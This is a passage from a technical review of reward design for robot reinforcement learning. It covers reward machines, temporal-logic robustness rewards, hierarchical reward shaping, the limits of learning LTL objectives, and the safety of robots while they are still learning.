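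With this larger state, the reward is Markov again. "Raised position, Unrinsed" and "raised position, Rinsed" are now different states, so dipping the probe can spoil the attempt in the first and advance it in the second. The machine's next state depends only on its current state and the robot's latest movement, so the combination is an ordinary MDP and any standard learning algorithm can work on it. The problem is larger, though, because with three working states the learner has to deal with every arm position three times.

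A reward machine with a single state gives an ordinary Markov reward. With more states, it can reward sequences, loops and choices between alternatives, but its memory is always finite. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that it can't keep an unlimited count of how many times something has happened. It can count up to a fixed limit, with one state for each number, so it can express a rule such as "at most two damaged parcels per shift".

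The learner can also use the machine to learn more from each movement. Suppose the robot dips an unrinsed probe and spoils the sample. The same movement would have been correct in the state Rinsed, and the learner can compute this from the machine's rules without repeating the movement. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore turn each real movement into one training example per machine state. They prove that simple Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy with these extra examples, provided the robot keeps trying every action in every state.

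They also tried training a separate small policy for each transition in the machine. This method often learns quickly, but each policy finishes its own step as fast as possible without regard to the next one. In their example, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. It learns to use the nearest coffee machine, even when another one would make the whole trip shorter.

A reward machine does not make learning the order of the steps safe, because a robot that learns by trial and error still has to dip an unrinsed probe to discover that doing so ends the attempt without a reward.

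### Picking and placing blocks

In *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2021), Camacho, Varley and colleagues trained a simulated arm at Google to move blocks using images from an overhead camera. Each action was to pick or place at one of the image's 51,200 pixels. One neural network estimated the Q-value of picking at each pixel, and another estimated the Q-value of placing there. The arm normally took the action with the highest estimate.

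One task was to stack a red block on another red block, which takes two actions. The other, called kitting, was to put three coloured blocks in their designated places, which takes six.

Camacho and colleagues built the reward machines from demonstrations. Hand-written detectors turned each image into a list of facts, such as "red block in gripper" or "blue block on table". Each distinct list became a machine state, and two states were linked if one directly followed the other in some demonstration.

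A machine built this way adds no memory, because its state depends only on which facts are true now. The tasks don't need memory either, since only the final arrangement of the blocks matters. The experiment therefore tests whether a reward machine makes a task easier to learn, and gives no evidence about tasks that a Markov reward can't express.

The team compared four versions of the learner:

| Learner | Reward | Machine state given as an input? |
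|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 for reaching the goal | no |
| Dense reward only | from the machine, at every step | no |
| Machine state only | 1 for reaching the goal | yes |
| Full version | from the machine, at every step | yes |

The dense reward is a form of potential-based shaping. The potential of a machine state is 0.7 to the power d, where d is the smallest number of steps from there to the goal, and the discount factor is also 0.7. The goal has a potential of 1, a state one step away has 0.7 and a state two steps away has 0.49. The reward for a move is 0.7 times the new potential, minus the old one:

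| Move | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Advance from two steps away to one | 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.49 | 0 |
| Stand still two steps away | 0.7 × 0.49 − 0.49 | −0.147 |
| Advance from one step away to the goal | 0.7 × 1 − 0.7 | 0 |
| Stand still one step away | 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.7 | −0.21 |
| Go back from one step away to two | 0.7 × 0.49 − 0.7 | −0.357 |

Every correct move gets a reward of 0, and every other move gets a negative reward. The best possible return from any state is therefore 0, and Camacho and colleagues argue that training a large neural network is more stable when its targets are near zero.

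Reaching the goal earns no separate reward. Shaping normally requires a final potential of zero so that it does not change the task, but here the potential at the goal is nonzero and serves as the task reward. An attempt that reaches the goal in n steps has a return of 0.7ⁿ minus the starting potential, so faster attempts score higher.

Camacho's reward avoids the problem in which Popov's arm held on to its brick and never stacked it. With no time limit, an arm that holds a block forever has a return of −0.7. An arm that keeps trying to stack and always fails has the same return, so any chance of success makes trying the better choice.

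### Why the dense reward was not enough

Even so, the learner trained on only the dense reward did not learn to stack reliably. It often finished the task, but it sometimes tried to place a block when it should have picked one up, or the reverse.

The right action depends on how many blocks are on the table. If there are two, the arm should pick one up. If there is one and the gripper holds the other, the arm should place the held block on top of it. Both actions target a red block on the table, so the two networks have to give different values to almost identical patches of the image.

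Camacho and colleagues trace the failure to the order in which the networks learned. Early in training, most of the useful examples came from demonstrations, in which every move is correct and has a value of 0. Both networks therefore learned to predict about 0 on red pixels, and they learned from the arm's failed attempts to predict negative values everywhere else. After a successful pick, both networks still predicted about 0 on the remaining block, so the arm had little basis for choosing between picking and placing. The mistakes that would have corrected this, such as two picks in a row on red blocks, were rare in the training data.

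The learned Q-values from one episode show the result:

| | Two blocks on table: pick | Two blocks on table: place | One block in gripper: pick | One block in gripper: place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 0 | −0.147 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Full version | −0.021 | −0.152 | −0.355 | −0.061 |
| Dense reward only | −0.073 | −0.090 | −0.150 | −0.112 |

With only the dense reward, the right action still scored higher, but by just 0.017 in the first situation and 0.038 in the second. Small errors in the estimates could reverse these gaps. In the full version, the gaps were 0.131 and 0.294.

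The image did contain the information that the learner needed. In an earlier version of the study, *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* (2020), the team trained the same type of network to name the machine state (the stage of the task) shown in each image. It learned this easily and with high accuracy. Learning to recognise the stage indirectly, through rewards for picking and placing, was much harder.

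Three variations of the stacking task support this explanation. When one block was green and the other red, the dense reward alone worked better than before, but the values for picking and placing still looked very similar. When one block was bigger than the other, the dense reward was enough. In the last variation, the simulator changed the blocks' colour whenever the gripper held one. The dense reward alone then worked as well as the full version, so a conspicuous visual cue could replace the machine state.

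For stacking, the reward machine's state indicates little more than whether the gripper is holding a block. An engineer could get that information from a gripper sensor instead, but the study did not compare the two. Even so, this information is unlikely to explain the whole benefit. In the 2020 kitting experiments, all four learners already received the colour of the held block as an input, and the full version still did much better than the others.

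### How much training it saved

Camacho and colleagues plot success rates as learning curves without stating final percentages, so the versions are most clearly compared by amount of training. In the kitting task, the full version reached what they call a good policy after 2,000 training steps. The learner with only the dense reward needed 10,000 steps to reach an "acceptable success rate", and the learner with only the machine state never learned a good policy.

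That is a fivefold reduction, although the paper's abstract gives it as sixfold. The 2020 version reports 200 steps against 1,500, a 7.5-fold reduction. None of these comparisons defines "good" or "acceptable" by a number, so the exact ratio means little, but a severalfold reduction is plausible.

In the stacking experiments, 800 training steps took 32,000 actions, or 40 per step. If kitting had the same ratio, the full version saved about 320,000 actions. At ten seconds per action, a real arm would take about 37 days to perform them.

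In the 2020 stacking tests, ten demonstrations improved the full version considerably, and it reached its best performance with about a hundred. Without demonstrations, the learner that had the machine state and the sparse reward did best.

The detectors and the reward machine arguably already solve the hard part of the task. Camacho and colleagues acknowledge that the detected facts are enough to plan it at a high level. If a block is out of place, the arm should pick it up, and if the gripper is holding a block, the arm should put it where it belongs. The arm only has to learn where in the image to act. An engineer might prefer to write that plan as a program and train a separate skill for each step. The program would also need the detectors, so using a reward machine instead adds little work, and it lets the learner choose between several valid orders.

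### Grasping in stages on a real hand

*Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine* (Li, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) uses a staged reward for a five-fingered robot hand. The hand first approaches the object and then grasps it, and each attempt ends in success, failure or the object being out of reach. Each stage has its own reward, actions and selection of observations. During the approach, for example, the hand can move but its fingers can't, which leaves three numbers to control instead of eight. The hand also receives a reward or penalty for moving from one stage to another.

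In 1,000 simulated grasps, the hand trained with Li and colleagues' reward machine succeeded 95 percent of the time. A method from another team that rewarded only changes of stage reached 84 percent, and one that rewarded only progress within each stage reached 71 percent. The choice of learning algorithm mattered more than the choice between these staged rewards, since the reward machine reached only 61 percent when Li and colleagues replaced PPO with SAC, another common algorithm.

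On the real robot, the hand succeeded in 83.3 percent of 60 grasps. Pressing had the lowest success rate of the six tasks, at 60 percent, compared with 96 percent in simulation. Li and colleagues blame the force-sensing glove on the robot's hand. Its eight sensors cover only a small area, and during pressing the hand often touched the object outside that area. When the researchers moved the sensors, pressing improved but the other tasks got worse.

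Unlike the simulator, the real glove did not report every contact exactly, and its readings help determine which stage the robot is in. Correct rules for changing stage can still fail if the robot can't detect the events they refer to.

### When detectors make mistakes

Even an accurate detector can often be wrong when it reports a rare event. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office grid with 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. The robot's coffee sensor is right 99 percent of the time, whether or not there is coffee. If the robot visited every square once, the sensor would on average report coffee correctly 1.98 times and falsely 1.06 times. A report of coffee is therefore true only 65 percent of the time.

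An ordinary reward machine would move to "has coffee" at the first report, so a false report would send the robot to the office without coffee. Parac and colleagues instead keep a probability for each machine state and give all the probabilities to the policy. After one report, the robot has coffee with probability 0.65 and does not with probability 0.35. The reward is an average over the possible machine states.

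A simpler approach is to accept every report whose probability is above some threshold. In one test where reports were right 80 percent of the time, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every report, so the robot learned nothing.

Keeping probabilities also has a flaw, because the calculation treats each report as new evidence. If the robot stays on the same square and gets the same report three times, the probability that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although the repeated reports add no new information. Parac and colleagues saw little effect from this in their experiments. It could matter more on a real robot, where a reflection may cause the same camera error fifty times a second.

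The robot also learned the machine itself from its successes and failures, using the same unreliable sensors. In the main tests, only the sensors for the first required event were unreliable. A learner that ignored sensor errors did well on all three office tasks with perfect sensors but did much worse with imperfect ones. The method that allowed for errors nearly matched a correct, hand-written machine on most tasks.

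With reports that were right 80 percent of the time, the robot could learn to visit up to three places in order. Its performance began to fall at four places and dropped sharply at five. Parac and colleagues explain that the learner needs some error-free examples of the whole task, and these become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. At 80 percent accuracy, three reports are all right 51 percent of the time, but five are all right only 33 percent of the time.

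In another test, all the relevant sensors were unreliable, and the robot did better with the machine it had learned than with the correct one. The correct machine could go straight from start to finish if the coffee and office sensors reported together, so false reports sometimes ended an attempt too early. The learned machine made such jumps less likely. The best machine for a robot can therefore depend on its sensors as well as the task.

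An alternative is to drop the machine and give the policy a memory. Parac and colleagues tried this with a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. It never solved the office tasks consistently, even with perfect sensors. In a second environment, where the robot had to touch moving coloured balls in order, it learned two of the three tasks more slowly and made no progress on the third. These are small simulated worlds with rewards only at the end, and a bigger network or rewards along the way might have improved the results. Even if the policy has a memory, something still has to check the order of steps to decide when to give the reward.

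### Getting the machine from examples

An engineer can write a reward machine by hand, translate it from temporal logic, or ask a language model to generate one. Camacho and colleagues built theirs from demonstrations, but someone still had to write the detectors.

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, get the detectors from the demonstrations as well. Their method relies on the important stages of a task appearing more often in video of an expert than the moments in between. A pretrained network turns each video frame into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups similar frames. The most typical frame in each group represents one stage. The detector for that stage is true whenever the current image is close enough to that frame, and the machine allows only the stage changes that occur in a demonstration.

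The experiments used five block tasks with a simulated arm. One demonstration was enough for stacking three blocks, because there is only one correct order. Putting three blocks in three places took six demonstrations, one for each possible order. Five blocks would take at least 30 demonstrations, because there are ten possible pairs of blocks to place first and three choices for the next block, and each demonstration shows only one of these 30 combinations.

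A detector based on images also has trouble with stages that look alike. In the probe task, the probe is in its holder both at the start and at the end. The clustering algorithm would probably group these frames together, so the machine could not tell a robot that has finished from one that has not started. This is the original problem of two histories that end in the same observed state.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) uses an expert's behaviour to tell such histories apart. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. For instance, an expert laboratory robot in the raised position goes to the rinse after one history and to the sample after another. Each such pair of histories rules out some possible machines and labelling functions, and a logic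 solver finds the ones that remain.

Shehab and colleagues tested the method in worlds of 16 squares. In one task, the expert patrolled four rooms in a fixed order. Without seeing any rewards or labels, the method recovered the machine and the division of the squares into rooms, though not their names. But histories of up to nine squares produced 414 million pairs, which filled about 25 gigabytes, and the computation took two hours. Using only the most informative pairs cut this to about 292,000 pairs and one hour.

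The method also assumes that the learner knows how likely the expert is to take each action after each history. In practice, the learner would have to estimate these probabilities from recordings, and a robot arm has far more than 16 positions. Shehab and colleagues describe their work as a foundation rather than a complete practical method.

### When the machine is wrong

A reward machine can be written incorrectly, like any other reward. If the engineer swaps "probe in rinse" and "probe in sample" in the table for the probe task, the robot will learn to dip the probe in the sample before rinsing it. An engineer would probably notice this mistake sooner than a badly chosen weight, because each row of the table is a statement about the task that a chemist could check.

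Reward machines built from examples can include steps or orders that the task doesn't require. In the kitting task, the order of the blocks does not matter, but the 2020 demonstrations always placed red first, then green, then blue. Camacho and colleagues found that this fixed order performed slightly better than a varied one, probably because it simplified exploration. It would become a problem if the red block were missing, since no demonstration shows what to do next.

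Reward functions can also leave out required steps. Parac and colleagues describe an office that the robot can reach only by passing the coffee machine. Every run that reaches the office has also collected coffee, so "reach the office" is enough to explain all the successes. A learner that prefers simple reward machines will therefore leave out the coffee step.

The same could happen in the laboratory if the training bench has a lid over the sample that opens only after the robot has rinsed the probe. A reward machine learned on that bench may contain only "probe in sample" and "probe in holder". It would give the right reward there every time, but on a bench without a lid it would also reward the robot for dipping a dirty probe.

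## Task rules written in temporal logic

The reward machine for the acidity probe needed a row for every event that advanced the task. An engineer can state the same rules more compactly in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about time. Software can then turn these rules into an automaton, such as a reward machine, or compute a reward from them directly.

Suppose someone puts a hot plate on the laboratory bench, and the instruction becomes "dip the probe in the sample, but not before rinsing it, and never go near the hot plate". This combines a goal, an order and a prohibition, and temporal logic has an operator for each:

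- F means "eventually". F sample is true if the probe is in the sample at some moment.
- U means "until". (¬sample) U rinse is true if the probe reaches the rinse at some moment and stays out of the sample at every moment before that. The sign ¬ means "not".
- G means "always". G clear is true if the probe is clear of the hot plate at every moment.

With ∧ for "and", the whole instruction is

F sample ∧ ((¬sample) U rinse) ∧ G clear.

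A formula like this is true or false of a whole trajectory rather than a single state, so its truth can depend on whether the robot rinsed the probe earlier.

### From a formula to a number

A reward of 1 for a true formula and 0 for a false one would be sparse. The robustness degree gives more information. It is a number that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size shows by how much. The rules for computing it are mechanical:

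- A basic condition becomes a signed distance. If "sample" means being within 2 cm of the sample, its robustness is 2 minus the distance in centimetres.
- "Not" changes the sign.
- "And" takes the minimum of its parts, and "or" takes the maximum.
- "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum.
- "A until B" looks at each moment in turn and takes the smaller of B's robustness at that moment and A's lowest robustness before it. The result is the highest of these values.

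Let "rinse" mean within 4 cm of the rinse, and "clear" mean more than 4 cm from the centre of the hot plate. The table gives the probe's distances, in centimetres, on two trajectories that differ only at the third moment:

| Moment | To rinse | To sample | To hot plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 17 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 8 |
| 3, going round the hot plate | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 3, taking a short cut | 9 | 9 | 3 |
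| 4 | 16 | 1 | 8 |

The robustness of each part follows from the rules:

| Part of the formula | Going round | Short cut |
|---|---|---|
| F sample | max(−15, −14, −8, 1) = 1 | max(−15, −14, −7, 1) = 1 |
| (¬sample) U rinse | 3 | 3 |
| G clear | min(6, 4, 2, 4) = 2 | min(6, 4, −1, 4) = −1 |
| Whole formula | min(1, 3, 2) = 1 | min(1, 3, −1) = −1 |

The "until" part is 3 because the probe is 3 cm inside the rinse region at moment 2 and was 15 cm outside the sample region before that. Every other moment gives a negative value.

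The short cut scores −1 however well the robot does everything else, because the score is the minimum across all the conditions and so depends only on the worst one. Dipping the probe in the exact centre of the sample would not change the score.

Negative scores can also rank trajectories in an order the designer would not want. A probe that never leaves its starting point is 15 cm short of the sample region, so it scores −15. A robot maximising robustness would therefore take the short cut rather than stay still, although only the short cut breaks the prohibition.

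### Visiting goals in order and placing toast

In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) used the robustness degree as a robot's entire reward. They wrote their tasks in truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), which applies to finite trajectories of any length and does not require a deadline for each step.

The robot gets this reward only at the end of each attempt, because robustness depends on the whole trajectory. The learning algorithm, relative entropy policy search, can work with one score per attempt. The robot makes a batch of attempts with random variations, and the algorithm gives each attempt a weight that grows exponentially with its score. The weighted average of the variations becomes the next policy.

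They first simulated a flat arm with three joints. In one task, it had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In a harder one, it had to visit three goals in order without returning to any of them, while avoiding three obstacles. They compared robustness with two hand-made rewards:

- The discrete reward gave 5 points for reaching the goal, or for visiting the goals in the right order, and −2 for being inside an obstacle. Visiting the goals in the wrong order cost 5.
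- The continuous reward subtracted the distance to the next goal and added the distances to the obstacles and, in the harder task, to the other goals. A systematic search chose the weights.

On the easier task, the tuned continuous reward did about as well as the robustness reward. On the harder task, the robustness reward did considerably better than either alternative, and the arm learned nothing useful with the discrete reward. Each result covers four training runs. However, the team scored all the policies by their robustness, which only the robustness reward had trained them to maximise.

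In the toast experiment, a real Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The formula required the robot never to hit the table or the toaster, to reach the slot eventually, to keep its gripper closed until then, and to keep it open from the next step onwards. The robot trained for 80 rounds of ten attempts, each lasting about six seconds, for a total of about 80 minutes of movement.

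The policy trained on robustness placed the toast in all ten test trials. A policy trained on a hand-made reward failed because it never learned when to open the gripper. That reward penalised distance from the slot and a wrong gripper position, and rewarded distance from the toaster. The team tuned the weights by hand but could not search them exhaustively on a physical robot, so better ones may exist.

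Li, Vasile and Belta argue that the minimum helps because it directs learning at the requirement the robot is furthest from meeting. A weighted sum rewards the arm for moving away from the toaster even when there is no risk of contact. But the minimum works only if the conditions have comparable scales. The gripper's position runs from 0 to 100. If distances were in metres, a half-closed gripper could score −50 while an arm half a metre from the slot scored −0.5, and the robot would be rewarded only for adjusting its gripper. The team rescaled the conditions by hand, so the method still needed some tuning.

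The formula did not make the learning safe either, because the robot learned to stay out of the toaster's space by entering it and being penalized. The team removed the toaster during training and made the penalty larger the deeper the arm moved into the space where the toaster would have stood.

### Cooking with rules and prior knowledge

*A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning* (Li, Serlin and colleagues, 2019) addressed both the delayed reward and the safety of training. In the demonstration, a Jaco arm grilled a sausage, put it in a bun and added ketchup, and a Baxter robot served the hot dog when a customer was present.

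Their software turns the TLTL formula into an automaton much like a reward machine. Each transition has a condition with its own robustness degree, and the reward at each step is the robustness of the onward transition whose condition is closest to being satisfied. The reward would rise as the probe approached the rinse and, after rinsing, as it approached the sample. As with a reward machine, the reward is Markov, and the robot no longer has to wait until the end to receive it.

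The engineer can also write general knowledge in the same language, such as "a gripper cannot be both open and closed", and the software joins it to the task formula with "and". Without the gripper fact, the automaton for grasping an object included a transition straight from start to finish, which the robot could take only by opening and closing its gripper at the same time. Adding the fact removed the transition. The software can also check before training whether the task contradicts the known facts.

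The system distinguishes conditions that the robot can influence from those it can't, such as whether a customer has arrived. When progress depends only on conditions it can't influence, the reward penalises movement, so the robot learns to wait.

To guard safety, the software finds the transitions that would make the task impossible to complete. A control barrier function then corrects any action that would bring the robot too close to triggering one. If h is the remaining margin, every step must satisfy

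h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(current state),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, a gripper 10 cm from a forbidden region must still be at least 8 cm away after the next step, and at least 6.4 cm after the one after that. The system makes the smallest change to the policy's action that meets this condition.

The forbidden regions change as the task progresses. The sample would be off limits to the probe until the robot had rinsed the probe, while the hot plate would stay off limits throughout. The barrier therefore enforces both the order of the steps and the ban on touching the hot plate.

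The margins stayed positive throughout simulated training. When the researchers replaced the barrier with a penalty, the robots broke the limits, though less severely as training went on. The barrier also improved the final policies, because the robots did not have to learn to avoid unsafe regions and their attempts lasted longer. General knowledge helped more with serving than with cooking, since the serving task involves more choices.

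The team also trained policies to imitate 200 demonstrations per robot. Neither imitation method learned to cook, and only one had any success at serving. An attempt counted as a success only if its robustness was positive, so a policy that copied the right movement slightly inaccurately could still fail.

The safety guarantee depends on a simple linear model of how the gripper moves. The guarantee covers only the gripper's position, so the arm's elbow could still hit something. The automaton can also grow quickly as the formula grows, and the one for cooking a hot dog already had 22 states and 43 transitions.

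### Ranking requirements instead of taking the minimum

The minimum gives every requirement equal importance, so a slightly jerky movement can hide that the robot has reached its goal. *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts requirements into safety, target and comfort classes. In its example, a car must never hit a wall, must complete a lap, and should keep to the centre of the track, stay between two speeds, steer gently and change its commands smoothly.

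Each requirement gets a score between 0 and 1. Safety scores are either 0 or 1, while the others rise gradually. The method multiplies each score by the scores of all the requirements in more important classes, and adds up the results. For the car, this gives

Ψ = safety + safety × target + safety × target × (sum of the five comfort scores).

Halfway round the track, a safe car with comfort scores adding up to 4.5 has Ψ = 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 3.75. If it hits a wall, its safety score and Ψ both drop to 0. The car's reward at each step is the change in Ψ, plus 1 for completing the lap. Ψ is therefore a potential function of the kind Ng and colleagues described, and the designer doesn't have to choose weights.

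The team tested the method on eight simulated tasks. They compared it with the experts' original rewards, with TLTL robustness, and with weighted sums that used either equal weights or weights that halved from one class to the next. The table gives the percentage of attempts that met all the safety requirements and reached the target, out of 500 attempts for each entry:

| Task | Experts' reward | TLTL robustness | Equal weights | Halving weights | HPRS |
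|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart, with an obstacle | 78 | 0 | 90 | 78 | 87 |
| Landing a spacecraft, with an obstacle | 72 | 0 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Two-legged walker, flat ground | 99 | 45 | 40 | 43 | 96 |
| Two-legged walker, rough ground | 29 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 85 |
| Driving a lap | 74 | 32 | 69 | 75 | 73 |
| Following another car | 97 | 12 | 73 | 81 | 99 |
| Four-legged robot | 96 | 0 | 73 | 7 | 90 |
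| Humanoid | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 74 |

HPRS was the only method that did reasonably well on every task. It did far better than the experts' reward on the rough-ground walking task but clearly worse on the humanoid task. A fifth alternative, which computes robustness over a sliding window of recent states, failed completely on seven of the eight tasks.

The TLTL policies were often safe but failed at the task. The humanoid, for example, met its safety requirement in 99 percent of attempts but never reached the target. Berducci and colleagues blame the minimum, which lets one dominant requirement hide the others. Their training set-up may also have contributed. They used standard algorithms that learn best from a reward at every step, and tuned some of them on the experts' rewards, whereas Li, Vasile and Belta had chosen an algorithm suited to a single score at the end.

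HPRS also does not put safety strictly first, and in general no single reward can. The paper proves that the shaping leaves the best policy the same as under the sparse reward, which is given only for reaching the target. Suppose one policy finishes 90 percent of laps and crashes in the other 10 percent, while another finishes 80 percent and never crashes. The sparse reward favours the one that crashes. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses an earlier version of the shaping that covers only the target and comfort, and treats the safety requirements as separate constraints.

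By the same proof, the comfort requirements should not affect which policy is best, yet adding them changed the robots' behaviour. According to *HPRS*, the walker on flat ground kept its body at a comfortable angle 80 percent of the time with these requirements and 33 percent without them. The proof assumes no discounting, but the walker trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so a small part of the potential remained as an ordinary reward, as in Jeon and colleagues' running experiments. This may be why the requirements had an effect.

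The comfort requirements can also conflict. Adding them increased the time the lap-driving car stayed below its maximum speed from 36 to 99 percent, but reduced the time it stayed above its minimum speed from 89 to 48 percent. Small real cars trained with HPRS also drove a lap and followed another vehicle, though the paper gives no success rates for them.

### High average robustness can mean frequent violations

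Most learning algorithms maximise the average score, and a policy can have high average robustness while usually breaking the rule. Suppose one policy has a robustness of 10 in 30 percent of attempts and −1 in the rest, while another always has a robustness of 1. The first policy ranks higher because it averages 2.3, even though it violates the formula in 70 percent of attempts and the second never does.

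Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, maximise the probability of satisfying a formula in signal temporal logic (STL). STL uses conditions on measured quantities and can attach time limits to its operators, such as "within ten seconds". Their method turns the formula into an automaton with a clock and adds the automaton's states and clock readings to the robot's state. The resulting reward is Markov, and any policy that earns the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability one, though training may not find such a policy. In simulation, the method learned faster than robustness rewards and satisfied long formulas more often.

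*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) addresses the delay differently, by calculating during the attempt the range in which the final robustness must lie. For instance, once the probe has come within 3 cm of the hot plate, its final score can be no higher than −1.

Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, replace the formula's robustness with a moving region called a tube. Any trajectory that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. The reward is positive inside the tube, highest at its centre and negative outside, so the robot needs to know only its state and the time. They tested this on a wheeled robot, a pole on a cart and a spacecraft.

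Someone has to construct the tube first, and it limits the robot to one route and timetable even if the formula allows others. Because rewards add up over time, the robot could also leave the tube briefly and make up the lost reward by staying close to the centre afterwards, although leaving it even once removes the guarantee.

### Formulas can be wrong too

Formal rules are only useful if people can tell whether they have written the right ones. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 STL specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag, and judged whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game. If not, they had to say whether no plan could satisfy it or some plans that satisfied it could lose.

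On average, the participants answered 45 percent correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so calling every one valid would have scored about 50 percent. Participants were biased toward answering "valid", and were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, which are the most important ones to catch. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Rewriting the formulas in English or as decision trees made no significant difference.

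An engineer might do better with her own formulas than the participants did checking other people's, but experts make mistakes too. In the toast paper, the printed robustness for "never hit the table or the toaster" takes the maximum of the two distances, whereas the paper's own rules give the minimum. With the maximum, the arm could hit the toaster without penalty as long as it was clear of the table. The mistake may exist only in print, since software generated the reward from the formula.

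A correct formula can also leave something out. The Baxter robot's arm quivered slightly as it placed the toast because the formula did not limit the effort in its joints.

### Rules without a deadline

Linear temporal logic (LTL), the standard form of temporal logic, applies to infinite trajectories. A rule such as "eventually reach the storeroom" sets no deadline, so no finite wait can prove that a robot has failed. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that no algorithm can learn rules of this kind with a general guarantee.

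The argument uses two environments that look the same. Suppose a robot faces two buttons. One opens the storeroom and the other locks it for good, but each press works only with probability p and otherwise does nothing. In one building the left button opens the storeroom, and in another the right one does. Until a press has worked, the robot can only guess which building it is in. If it always presses the button that opens the storeroom, it will eventually get in, but if it always presses the one that locks it, it never will.

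To choose correctly with probability at least 1 − δ in either building, the robot needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

practice steps. For 90 percent confidence, this is about 160 steps if p is 0.01, 16,000 if p is 0.0001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The robot doesn't know p, so no fixed amount of practice is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on a problem like this and found that they needed more and more practice as p fell.

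An ordinary discounted reward avoids this difficulty. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.0001, a reward of 1 for entering the storeroom is worth only about 0.01 at the start, so choosing the wrong button barely lowers the expected return. Under the temporal-logic rule, the same mistake turns certain success into certain failure.

The same limit applies to "always avoid the hot plate", since a violation could come at any time. Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL rule can be learned with a guarantee in every finite environment exactly when some fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether the robot has satisfied it. "Reach the storeroom within 500 steps" and "avoid the hot plate for the next 500 steps" both meet this condition.

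Most robot tasks can have such a deadline. In Li, Vasile and Belta's toast task, each attempt lasted 100 steps, which was enough to decide whether the robot had followed the formula. The impossibility result therefore does not rule out learning that task. But the positive result doesn't guarantee success either, because it covers only finite sets of states and actions, and a robot arm moves continuously.

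A deadline also changes the rule. A robot that avoids the hot plate for 500 steps may touch it on step 501, and a deadline that is too short can make a feasible task impossible. For a robot that has to patrol a building indefinitely, the engineer can instead supply some knowledge of the environment, such as a minimum probability for any event that can happen. If every button press works at least 1 percent of the time, the robot cannot face the one-in-a-million case. Other algorithms compute a bound on how far their policy is from optimal after the available practice, though in the worst case the bound is too loose to be useful.

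## Safety while the robot is still learning

When a limit exists only as a penalty in the reward, as Padalkar and colleagues point out, the robot has to break it to learn it. The argument has four steps:

1. The learning algorithm can't read the code of the reward function. It receives only the number that follows each action.
2. A penalty for breaking a limit is zero until the robot breaks the limit.
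3. The robot therefore has to break the limit, usually many times, before its policy reliably stays within it.
4. There are some limits that a real robot must never break, even in training.

A reward can describe the task correctly and be easy to learn from, yet still allow accidents during training. If a robot practises with boiling water, it has to spill some before it can learn from a penalty for spilling, even if the penalty is perfectly chosen.

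### Ways around the argument

An engineer can make a penalty start before the robot reaches a safety limit, as Panchal and colleagues did with joint accelerations. Suppose the robot starts losing points when its hand is 10 cm from the table, and loses more as the hand gets closer. It can then learn to keep away without ever touching the table. But an untrained policy moves the robot almost at random, so the robot may hit the table before it has learned anything from the penalty.

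Researchers usually handle the fourth step by letting the robot break its limits in simulation. Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* with the Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without a map. Policies trained with an ordinary reward succeeded about 95 percent of the time but wasted movement. The robot sometimes turned back and forth on the spot, turned the long way round, or turned away from a target straight ahead.

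The team wrote a rule against each habit as a small program that marks certain actions as blocked. One rule, for instance, blocks a seventh left turn in a row, because the robot turns 30 degrees at a time and would pass 180 degrees. During training the robot could still take a blocked action, but each one added 1 to a count that the team used Lagrange multipliers to keep low. The robot learned the rules by breaking them, which did no harm because it trained in a simulator. The team then used verification software to check safety properties of the trained networks, and ran the policy on a real Turtlebot.

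Training in simulation only works if the simulator includes the hazard and models it well. In the doctoral thesis *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Padalkar (2026) points out that contact between objects is hard to simulate accurately and that building a realistic simulation is slow. Some robots also need to keep learning after they leave the simulator. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) give worn motors and faulty sensors as reasons.

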